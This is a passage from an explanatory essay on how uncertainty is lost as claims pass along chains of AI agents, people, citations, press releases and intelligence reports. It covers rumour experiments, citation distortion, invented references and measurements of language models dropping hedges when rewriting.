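Two reports can also be partly dependent on each other. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of this debate, gives the example of two experts who separately read a new book and accept its claim. Each uses their own expertise to judge the book, so two experts are better evidence than one. But the shared source still limits how reliable their agreement can be. Suppose a log file is right 95% of the time and each agent reads it correctly 90% of the time, with independent reading errors. One agent's report is then 86% likely to be right, and two matching reports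 are 94% likely to be right. Adding more agents can't raise this above 95%, because they would all repeat any error in the log.

### When passing a claim on is evidence

Coady's point about rumours suggests that a relaying agent can add evidence for a finding by passing it on, provided it drops findings it considers implausible. Suppose it passes on 90% of true findings and 60% of false ones. Its decision to pass one on then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability of a claim from 70% to about 78%. That is a real gain, but far too small to justify stating the claim as fact.

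The gain depends on the agent judging by something the reader hasn't already taken into account. Background knowledge from the agent's training would count, and the data processing inequality doesn't apply to an agent that uses such knowledge. An agent that keeps only confidently worded findings adds nothing for a reader who can see the original wording. The reader also needs some idea of how often the agent passes on true findings and how often it passes on false ones. A developer could estimate these rates by testing the agent on a mix of findings known to be true or false.

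Several filters in a row are easy to overcount. If five agents each apply a filter with a ratio of 1.5 and their judgments are independent, a 70% claim rises to 95%. If they all run on the same model and apply the same standard of plausibility, the last four will pass nearly everything the first one passed, and the claim rises only to about 78%. Plausibility is also a poor guide when the true cause is unusual. Recent configuration changes cause outages so often that most filters would pass a claim blaming one, whether or not it was true.

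### Agreement after agents communicate

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI agents fail together and how much communication adds to this. They made 20 agents by combining four small open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The agents answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, and the most common answer became the panel's answer.

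The team compared five arrangements. In one, the agents worked alone. In a debate, each agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each saw every earlier answer before giving its own. In a hub, one agent saw the answers of the others, which worked alone. In a tree, answers passed upwards in small groups. The chain is closer to the information cascade than to pure relaying, because every agent saw the question and could work it out for itself.

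Even when agents worked alone, on different models and with different prompts, the correlation in which questions they got right was about 0.35. Sharing a model added 0.10, while sharing a prompt added less than 0.01, so giving copies of a model different instructions did very little to make them independent. Putting agents in a debate added 0.12, and putting them in a chain added 0.18. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n equally correlated votes are worth, when averaged, is n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). By this formula, 20 agents with a correlation of 0.35 are worth about 2.6 independent ones. In a chain, where the correlation rises to about 0.53, they are worth about 1.8. These conversions are rough, since some of the correlation may only reflect questions that are hard for every model.

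In the paper's test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 31.73% of the agents that had been right alone were wrong in the chain. The figure was 23.12% in the hub arrangement, where all the agents except the hub still worked alone, so most of the changes there must be ordinary variation between runs. The chain's own effect is therefore probably closer to nine percentage points than to 32. Other agents changed from wrong to right, and average accuracy was slightly higher in the chain than without communication, by 0.62 points on TruthfulQA and 5.66 on a set of school mathematics problems.

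Communication can make agents' agreement a better or worse guide to accuracy. Huang and colleagues treated the share of agents behind the winning answer as the panel's confidence and measured the average gap between that share and the panel's accuracy. The gap was 18.00 points for agents working alone, 14.59 after a debate and 19.48 in a chain. The chain's result varied enormously between benchmarks, and on TruthfulQA agreement was much higher than accuracy.

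Debate makes agents' errors more correlated, but it can still reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy because vote share is a crude measure of confidence. When agents work alone, the wrong ones often scatter across different answers, so an answer with 60% of the votes can be right far more than 60% of the time. Debate probably helps by moving more agents to the leading answer when that answer is right, but it does harm when it moves them to a popular misconception.

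Huang and colleagues also trained a system, CAGE-CAL, to estimate whether a panel is right by comparing how its agents behave after communicating with how they behave alone. It reduced the average gap from 18.04 to 5.56 points. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on knowing who communicated with whom, because rescaling the vote share using questions with known answers reduced the gap to 6.98. The comparison was more useful for telling correct panels from incorrect ones. Given one of each, CAGE-CAL ranked the correct panel higher about 84% of the time, compared with about 73% for vote share.

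CAGE-CAL needs an extra run in which the agents answer alone, and several hundred similar questions with known answers. A company investigating a new kind of outage won't have those answers. It can still save each agent's conclusion before that agent sees any others, which at least shows how many agents reached the diagnosis without hearing it from another.

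## What people drop when they retell a story

Laplace's formula treats a claim as a single item that each witness either repeats or gets wrong. Real messages have parts, and people who retell them lose some parts much faster than others. Psychologists have studied this since 1902, when William Stern ran the first experiments on passing an account along a chain of people, according to Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*.

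The best-known early experiments are Frederic Bartlett's, from 1932. The chapter *Experiments on Remembering* introduces his method, which he called serial reproduction. One person reproduces a text from memory, a second person reproduces the first one's version, and so on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes how Bartlett's British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture. Bartlett was more interested in how each version changed than in counting what went missing.

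### Levelling, sharpening and assimilation

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman counted the details people dropped. Their 1945 paper *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, describes experiments with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, schoolchildren and police officers. The experimenters projected a picture of a busy scene, and someone described about twenty of its details to a volunteer who couldn't see the screen. The volunteer repeated the description to a second person, who repeated it to a third, until six or seven people had taken part. The experimenters told them to be as accurate as possible and didn't let them ask questions.

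In eleven of these experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, even though almost no time passed between hearing and telling. The loss was steepest at the start. By the end, the description was short enough to repeat by rote, so the last two versions were the most alike.

Allport and Postman called this shortening "levelling". They used "sharpening" for the way the surviving details become more prominent, and "assimilation" for the way people alter details to fit what they expect. In retellings, a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives usually became one carrying medical supplies. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments that used it, the razor was in the Black man's hand by the final version.

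One of their cases comes close to confidence laundering. A participant who had heard a badly confused description of a subway scene inferred that there must have been "an accident". Later participants found this plausible, accepted it and elaborated on it. None of them had seen the picture, so their only basis for the accident was one person's inference from a confused description.

These experiments show much less about hedges, because Allport and Postman counted all the details together and a description of a picture in plain view contains little to be unsure about. They write that a report that Mr. X paid $1.50 a pound for black-market chicken last week usually turns into "I hear they are charging $1.50 a pound", which loses the buyer and turns one purchase into the going rate. But a Black participant who heard a figure described as Black, with no hedge, reported that the figure was "possibly"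 Black. Allport and Postman thought their Black participants wanted to play down a racial caricature, which suggests that people can add doubt when they have a reason to.

### How alarm outlasts the facts

Moussaïd and colleagues ran a more natural version in 2013, with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on.

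The team identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three, all distorted, reached the last. People along that chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Different chains lost different information. At the first position, an average of 53% of what one chain mentioned was missing from another, and by the tenth this had risen to 87%.

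The overall slant survived better than the facts. Statements that triclosan was dangerous faded more slowly than statements that it was safe. According to the team's fitted curves, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth position, and the number of positive ones to about 11%. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to leave out more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved their own judgment about 45% of the way towards the slant of what they heard. That figure is rough because almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the team had to estimate people's starting views from their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics.

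People can become more alarmed about a chemical without becoming more certain that it is dangerous. The retelling still resembles confidence laundering, because the last listeners had a definite impression and almost none of the evidence for or against it.

### What happens to hedges

The most direct test of whether hedges survive retelling is *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025). In the study, 540 people listened to recorded forecasts about house prices in a city and a retailer's revenue, then passed each one on in a voice message. The forecasts varied in whether they predicted a rise or a fall, and in whether the speaker sounded sure and well informed or doubtful. Participants could earn a bonus for messages that changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original had. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling.

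Between 87% and 95% of the retellings included the prediction, depending on who coded them, but only 30% to 45% included any sign of how reliable it was. The longest retellings were no better, so lack of room wasn't the reason. Listeners to the originals rated the strong forecasts 1.18 standard deviations more reliable than the weak ones. After a single retelling, the difference fell by about 90%, to 0.12. The equivalent difference for the prediction itself fell by about a third.

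Retelling made weak forecasts seem more reliable and strong ones less reliable, by similar amounts. Average confidence hardly changed, even though listeners knew when they were hearing a retelling. Confidence laundering describes only the effect on weak forecasts. Well-supported claims also lost credibility they deserved, and making every relayed claim sound less certain would worsen that loss.

In a further experiment the speakers gave their confidence as a number, either 90% or 10%, but only about a quarter of people repeated the figure, and the loss of reliability was still 89%.

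People left out reliability even though they rated it about as useful as the prediction for earning the bonus and could recall it when asked. When Graeber and colleagues told people that their payment depended equally on both, 65% of the reliability information was still lost, against 40% for the prediction. The gap disappeared when the recording screen reminded people to mention both. The most likely explanation is that reliability doesn't come to mind while people are talking. If so, a prompt at the moment of writing should help more than a general instruction to be faithful, at least with people.

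This experiment covers only one retelling. But if the first retelling removes 90% of the distinction between strong and weak claims, later retellings in a longer chain can remove only the remaining 10%.

### What happens to sources

People retelling a story can drop its source as easily as a hedge. In *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020), participants imagined hearing a rumour from a childhood friend, for instance that a serial killer was in town. Some versions had a credible source, such as another friend's father who was a police officer on the case. Participants then typed a warning to their best friend, who asked how they knew. Even when asked, 36.5% of the people given a credible source left it out. Only 3.1% of those not given a credible source invented one. Altay and colleagues excluded the few people who named no source at all, so the true share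 who left out the credible source was probably slightly higher.

People who kept the police officer often dropped someone else from the chain of sources. A rumour from a friend's friend whose father is an officer should gain another friend at each retelling, but most people cut the chain back to the usual length. The researchers call this "source shortening", and it makes a rumour more believable. On a seven-point scale, people rated a rumour from a credible friend of a friend at 4.11, and one with an extra friend in between at 3.33. In a replication, the ratings were 3.68 and 3.19. Removing a link can therefore raise confidence without any new evidence, even if the teller repeats everything about the killer word for word.

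Altay and colleagues used their results to model longer chains. When each person hears the rumour from only one other person, about 80% of the rumours end up attributed to "a friend". But people often hear a rumour several times. Each telling that names a credible friend of a friend has about a 45% chance of passing that attribution on. Someone who hears two such tellings will pick it up 0.9 times on average, so it slowly dies out, while with three the average is 1.35 and it can persist. The attribution is false by then, because the officer is many more than two steps away.

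### When rumours stay accurate

Some researchers who study rumours outside the laboratory dispute that retelling generally makes claims less accurate. The main evidence is Caplow's *Rumors in War* (1947), a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific. By Shibutani's account, Caplow found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped passing rumours through people who had proved unreliable.

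*A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955) also reports no distortion, in sharp contrast to the laboratory chains. A school principal abruptly removed four girls from their classroom, and the researchers planted a rumour connecting them with some missing examination papers. The rumour survived for a different reason, though. It was very short, and Allport and Postman had already found that short statements survive well. The researchers had also made it up, and the pupils' faithful retelling did not make it true. Caplow's soldiers ended up with better information because they could find out which reports were wrong.

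Altay and colleagues, citing a review by Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, write that rumours among coworkers about their professional life are nearly always true. This doesn't prove that retelling corrected them, because a rumour started by someone who saw the redundancy list may have been accurate from the beginning. Some of the research also relies on memory. For *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed senior communications executives about rumours they had dealt with.

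Discussion can also spread errors. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes a prison where inmates discussed who was informing on them until they reached a consensus, then demanded that everyone accept it. Shibutani describes a town where residents kept adding incriminating details about the man they suspected of murdering a 15-year-old girl. In both cases, people could not easily check the answer and relied on agreement instead.

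### Which laboratory rules cause the loss

Allport and Postman listed five differences between their experiment and real life, and expected only one, the ban on questions, to make the laboratory chains less accurate. DiFonzo cites a laboratory study that lends this some support, in which chains stayed more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss the rumour. But the triclosan chains lost most of the facts even though discussion was unlimited.

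A listener can ask about things the teller knows but didn't mention. This may recover a lot at the first retelling, since Graeber and colleagues' participants usually remembered how reliable a forecast was. If the first listener doesn't ask, they never learn it, and people who later hear the story from them can't recover it by asking. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people requesting information almost never explicitly asked how reliable it was.

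The rule against going back to the source probably matters more. After the first person had read the articles about triclosan, the experimenters shut down the computer, so nobody could settle a disagreement by checking the articles. Caplow's soldiers could ask an officer. Even Allport and Postman, who thought no rumour deserved any credibility, accepted that reports that proved trustworthy had usually circulated where people could consult a secure standard of evidence, such as a newspaper. The importance of the rule is still an inference from very different situations. Soldiers in danger also had a strong reason to care about the truth, could hear the same report from several people, and could choose whom to believe and what to pass on. Laboratory chains usually remove all of these conditions at once.

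### How AI pipelines compare

An AI pipeline often has the same restrictions as a laboratory chain. An agent may receive a single account without the evidence behind it, from another agent that has already finished its work and can't be questioned. A repair agent that receives a wrong diagnosis usually has no record of how often the same log-reading agent was wrong before, so it can't stop listening to an unreliable teller, as the soldiers did.

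Developers make these choices, however, and can easily change some of them. Software can keep the original logs for any later agent to open, or it can run the first agent again with a question. Access alone may not be enough, because an agent without the soldiers' reason to check, which was danger, will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

The clearest difference is that people in these experiments spoke or wrote from memory, while an agent normally has the text it received in front of it as it writes. An agent that drops "may" hasn't forgotten the word the way a person would. The human results are therefore a poor guide to how often language models drop hedges, and researchers have to measure that by testing the models themselves.

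Software can also copy a sentence exactly any number of times, which no chain of people does reliably. The outage pipeline could have carried the log-reading agent's original sentence all the way to the repair agent. But exact copying preserves errors too, so once an agent has written "Cause: configuration change", every copy will repeat the mistake.

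## How citations and official reports turn a guess into a fact

Like AI agents, scientists and intelligence analysts usually have the earlier text in front of them when they write, so forgetting can't explain most of the hedges they drop. They also leave a written record of each version, so researchers can see where a claim became more certain and whether anyone had new evidence for it by then.

### From conjecture to fact

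*Laboratory Life*, a 1979 book by the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, studies Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute and sorts scientists' statements into five types, from conjecture to unspoken fact. The right-hand column of the table applies this scale to the outage example.

| Type | Kind of statement | The outage claim in that form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, often made in conversation or at the end of a paper | "Perhaps the 14:02 change had something to do with it" |
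| 2 | A claim with a comment on how good the evidence is | "Some evidence points to the change, but the database logs are unchecked" |
| 3 | A claim attributed to someone | "The log-reading agent reported that the change caused the outage" |
| 4 | A plain statement, as in a textbook | "The change caused the outage" |
| 5 | Something so familiar that nobody bothers to state it | The repair agent reverts the change without comment |

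Latour and Woolgar use the word "modalities" for the phrases that qualify a claim or attribute it to someone. A claim moves towards type 5 as people remove its modalities, and moves back if a critic adds some. Near type 5, readers can no longer see whose claim it was or what work it was based on.

Science couldn't function without this. A geneticist doesn't cite evidence that DNA carries genes, and a paper that qualified every such statement would be unreadable. But the scale describes only wording, so a claim that ten laboratories have confirmed and a claim that nobody has tested can both reach type 4. To tell them apart, someone has to check which experiments took place between one wording and the next.

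### One claim about a muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines a single medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Many specialists seemed to accept this as likely or established.

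Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. He recorded what each one stated about the claim and which papers its authors cited to support that statement, then classed each of the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked 17% of this work, including every paper with original data. Greenberg then identified the papers with the most authority in the citation network, using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages.

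The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. Only four of them had data from patients' muscle, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. In 28 patients the researchers found no affected muscle fibres, and in the other seven they found five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical sample. The six papers received 6% of the 214 citations to original data, and the four supportive papers received 94%. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had also written two of the neglected ones, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the imbalance. Its members left one of the two uncited, although they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

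Greenberg named the ways authors distorted the evidence. Only some of these distortions meet the three conditions for confidence laundering: the claim survives, its certainty rises, and nobody adds evidence.

| Greenberg's term | What authors did | Example | Laundering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored contrary findings | 31 of 32 citations to patient data in papers on animal and cell models went to the four supportive papers | No, because the fault is in what they left out |
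| Amplification | Cited papers without data as support | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group | Yes, if readers take the repetition for evidence |
| Citation diversion | Changed the meaning of a finding | Three papers cited a study as confirmation although it found no protein in three of its five patients | No, because the claim changed |
| Citation transmutation | Cited a hypothesis as a fact | "May represent early changes" became a flat statement | Yes |
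| Dead end citation | Cited papers that don't mention the claim | 9 of 37 citations for a claim about timing | No, because the source made no such claim |
| Back door invention | Presented conference abstracts as full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts | Yes, because the source gains a status it never had |

Transmutation is the closest match. It happened to the narrower claim that β amyloid builds up before the muscle shows other abnormalities, which would make the protein a more plausible cause of the disease. Greenberg found this claim in 27 papers, stated variously as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. One early paper had proposed only that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, but a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come first.

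One paper offered the same claim as a hypothesis. Another cited that paper and called the claim likely. A grant proposal then cited both papers, stated the claim as fact and used it to justify the proposed research. Greenberg had requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or some kind of invention.

Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, but the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A path is any route a reader could follow from paper to paper through citations. When a new review cites an older one, it gains every path that starts from the older review, so the number of paths grows rapidly even if nobody does another experiment. The 777-fold increase is therefore a poor measure of how much belief grew, but it shows how much support a claim can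 seem to have when most citations to original data lead back to one laboratory. A reader who treated each path as separate evidence would count the same data many times.

Greenberg also simulated what would have happened without citation bias. In the simulation, everyone who supported the claim also cited the contrary data available at the time, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding citations to a paper is almost certain to raise its authority.

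### How far one network generalises

Greenberg's study can't show how common these distortions are, because he examined only one claim and chose it for its importance to patients' care rather than at random. He studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true, and he acknowledges that readers can reasonably disagree about what a passage means.

People who cite the study have not always kept to those limits. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording scientific claims and their evidence, credits Greenberg with showing that citation distortion "remains a common and unaddressed problem", but one network can't show that the problem is common. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, wrongly described the claim Greenberg studied as a belief about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

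Greenberg's network looks like an extreme case, and citation bias is usually much milder. *Selective citation in scientific literature*, a study of research on the health effects of the chemical bisphenol A, found that authors were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a positive study as a negative one. A meta-analysis of several fields gave a similar figure. In Greenberg's network, the supportive data papers averaged about 50 citations each and the critical ones about two, though these measures aren't strictly comparable.

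Plain misquotation is easier to measure, and it is common. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, even in a paraphrase. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0% are seriously wrong, usually because the source doesn't support the claim at all. If authors made serious errors independently at that rate, about a third of five-step chains would contain at least one.

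The rate has not improved since the 1980s. The same researchers' earlier estimate, in Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, was higher, at 25.4%, but the difference comes from a change of method. Many of the original studies counted references rather than quotations. An author may quote one reference several times, so the newer calculation allows for the extra quotations. It gives a rate of 17.0% for the 28 older studies.

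These figures set a rough limit on how far to trust a citation, but they don't measure laundering, because researchers in this field classify errors as major or minor, not by whether they strengthen or weaken a claim.

They may also miss some hops. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from another paper but cite only the original. Participants in the rumour experiments did much the same when they left a friend out of the chain of sources. A reader will assume that the author has read the original, and so will trust the claim more than a secondhand account deserves.

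### Circular citation and papers that don't exist

Greenberg found a version of circular citation in the animal research. Researchers who believed that patients' muscle overproduces β amyloid built animal models that overproduce it. Others then cited the models to support that belief, though the models contained no data on whether patients have the protein.

Circular citation can even make a nonexistent paper look real. This happened before language models existed. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a made-up article, in a made-up journal, with almost 400 citations in a major database. Language models have since made invented references far more common. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the team counted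 only the failures above the rate seen before language models spread. They estimate that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend up to August continued.

Zhao and colleagues tracked a sample of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

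Smaller studies also found an increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, found that the number at one conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One of its examples had a real title but entirely wrong authors, which a title search alone would miss.

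Researchers were citing an article called "Education Governance and Datafication" under the names of the education researcher Ben Williamson and a colleague, but Williamson had never written it. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, followed the invented reference through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated it as a real source. It had 43 citations there by the time Tay (2025) published *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*.

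Google Scholar can create an entry for a work that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. An author who checks whether Williamson's supposed article exists may therefore find an entry with dozens of citations. The entry comes only from those citations, so it adds no evidence that the article exists, but it will probably make the author more confident that it does.

It is less clear how many of these authors copied the reference from one another. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* examines the same invented article and argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two people who have never read each other's work could therefore get the same invented reference from a chatbot. Their agreement would then come from a shared method, as with Barnett's strut-watchers, rather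 than from a chain. A reader who counts citations is equally misled in either case.

Even the large audit by Zhao and colleagues has this weakness. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so an invented reference could pass if enough papers had cited it. Their total is therefore more likely to be too low. They found a steep rise since 2024 in entries that appear in other papers' references but match no real publication. They also think invented titles are the easiest form of the problem to detect, and that authors more often cite real papers for claims those papers don't make.

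### Press releases and health news

Findings often reach the public through a short chain, from a journal article to a university press release to a news story. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by leading UK universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

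| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after such a release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or laboratory studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, about seven in ten of the exaggerated causal stories followed a release that was already exaggerated. Journalists seem mostly to have repeated the universities' exaggerations. The study can't prove this, because press officers and journalists may have overstated the same findings independently.

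The 33% is an upper limit on how often press officers laundered the main claim, because it also includes changes to what was being claimed. Sumner and colleagues rated causal claims on a seven-level scale of strength. A step from "might increase cancer risk" to "increases cancer risk" makes the same claim more certain, but a step from "is associated with" to "might increase" replaces a correlation with a possible cause.

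Exaggeration brought the universities little detectable benefit. Among releases about correlations, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims received news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that overstatement in press releases later declined, though other things may have caused the decline.

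Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, to test whether caution reduces news coverage. They worked with nine UK press offices on 312 press releases, and randomly chose which would get a suggested statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, a suggested rewording of the main claims to match the evidence, both, or only an irrelevant change of word. The press offices could refuse the suggestions, and they accepted 66 of the 111 proposed statements.

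Releases that the team had picked for rewording received coverage 55% of the time, the same as the rest. Releases for which the team suggested adding a statement were covered 53% of the time, against 56% for the others. The statistical range for that difference only just included zero, so the suggestion may have slightly reduced coverage. When the team instead compared releases by what they actually contained, those with such a statement were covered more often (66% against 52%), but that comparison isn't random because the press offices had decided which releases to change.

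Few news stories passed the caution on to readers. When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with practically none when the release had no caveat. These figures also come from the non-random comparison. The random one showed a smaller difference, 15% against 10%, which could be chance. The difference was smaller partly because many press offices had begun to write more cautiously without being prompted.

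Later reports may be more likely to keep cautious wording when it is in the claim itself than when it is in a separate caveat. When a press release's claims matched the evidence, 60% of the news headlines that followed also matched it, compared with 32% for other releases. The comparison with caveats is loose, since a headline, unlike a caveat, can get there by luck.

### Layering in the intelligence on Iraq

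In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) unanimously concluded that the agencies had overstated most of the key judgments or lacked the raw intelligence to support them. In a few important cases, it found a "layering effect", in which analysts built assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainty.

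In the committee's clearest example, analysts considered the presence of a particular tanker truck a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was the main basis for the Estimate's conclusion that Iraq had resumed producing chemical agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of them.

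This differs from laundering in the strict sense because the claim itself changes at each layer, from a truck to a shipment to a stockpile. It can be harder to spot because nobody has to delete a hedge. An analyst only has to base the next conclusion on an uncertain one. If each of three inferences has a 70% chance of being right when the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is about 34%, although each looks reasonable on its own. The repair agent in the outage example does something similar when it changes the live system based on a guess about the cause.

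The committee called building on earlier judgments legitimate and often useful, but it objected that readers of the Estimate couldn't see how little direct evidence those judgments rested on. The schedule probably made this worse. The drafters had about three weeks and began by taking language from existing papers.

The Estimate's summary lost uncertainty more simply. In PBS's *intelligence failures background report*, John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, admitted that the agencies had published the short summary at the front without enough caveats. The full text explained the doubts and disagreements at greater length, but apparently not everyone read it, which is the same problem as with the footnote described earlier.

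The committee also found that analysts shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They tended to accept reports that fitted this view and discount those that didn't. Better labels might not have prevented the failure, because analysts who were already convinced may not have felt any uncertainty to pass on.

### Whether the reforms worked

In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued a directive requiring analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it. *Analytic Standards* (2022) is a later version of that directive. ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets rules for sourcing the information in finished reports.

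The National Intelligence University (2024) reviewed the use of confidence levels in a paper completed in 2019. The Iraq Estimate had included confidence levels without explaining them, and the 2007 directive didn't define them either. Most agencies agreed on the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on the criteria for using them, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" for most reports. Readers learn little from a label that rarely changes, just as they learn little from a boilerplate "may".

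Readers also confused confidence with probability. An analyst can think an invasion likely but have only moderate confidence in that estimate because the sources are thin. From 2013, a senior official required analysts to state the two separately in some of the most important reports, and ODNI included the change in its 2015 directive. The confusion continued, and the university's paper concluded that, after years of revisions, the agencies still had not shown that confidence levels give readers an accurate picture of the uncertainty.

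Checking whether reports meet the standards is also difficult. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested how consistently people apply them. According to *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial on the research, single raters were unreliable, and a dependable assessment required a group of at least three. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the directive also assumes good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

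Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue more broadly that the agencies adopted many of their methods on the word of respected insiders instead of testing them, and that some methods could even be making analysis worse. The possible harm is a hypothesis, and without tests, the reforms haven't been shown either to work or to fail. A direct test would give analysts the same evidence with and without the labels, then measure how sure their readers became. This would be slow and expensive with analysts, but researchers can run much the same test on language models thousands of times.

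## What language models do to hedges when they rewrite a text

Agents often rewrite a finding when they pass it on. Belem and colleagues tested what rewriting does to hedges by asking language models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, then checking whether each rewrite sounded as certain as its source.

They call the failure certainty distortion. If c is a text's expressed certainty, from 0 to 1, each rewrite differs from its source by

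δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. It includes falls in certainty as well as rises, so only part of it can be confidence laundering.

### How the team measured certainty

The team had no reliable way to score a single text, so it used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare each source with its rewrite. The model received them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the source, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favoured different texts, the team counted a tie.

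People often disagree about which of two texts sounds more certain, so the team compared the judge with the participants' average opinion. Over 240 pairs, the judge's correlation with that average was 0.47, which is modest but higher than the 0.34 correlation between a typical participant and the average of the others.

In a trial of an earlier version, the judge correctly identified 91 of 100 deliberate increases in certainty and 99 of 100 decreases. But it also found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. A distortion rate of around 13% may therefore be mostly noise.

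### Results after one rewrite

The science sentences were 397 findings from published papers, and the medical ones were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The team picked half of the medical sentences because they contained hedges. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the science findings for *The New York Times* and the X-ray findings for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the source's certainty.

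| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

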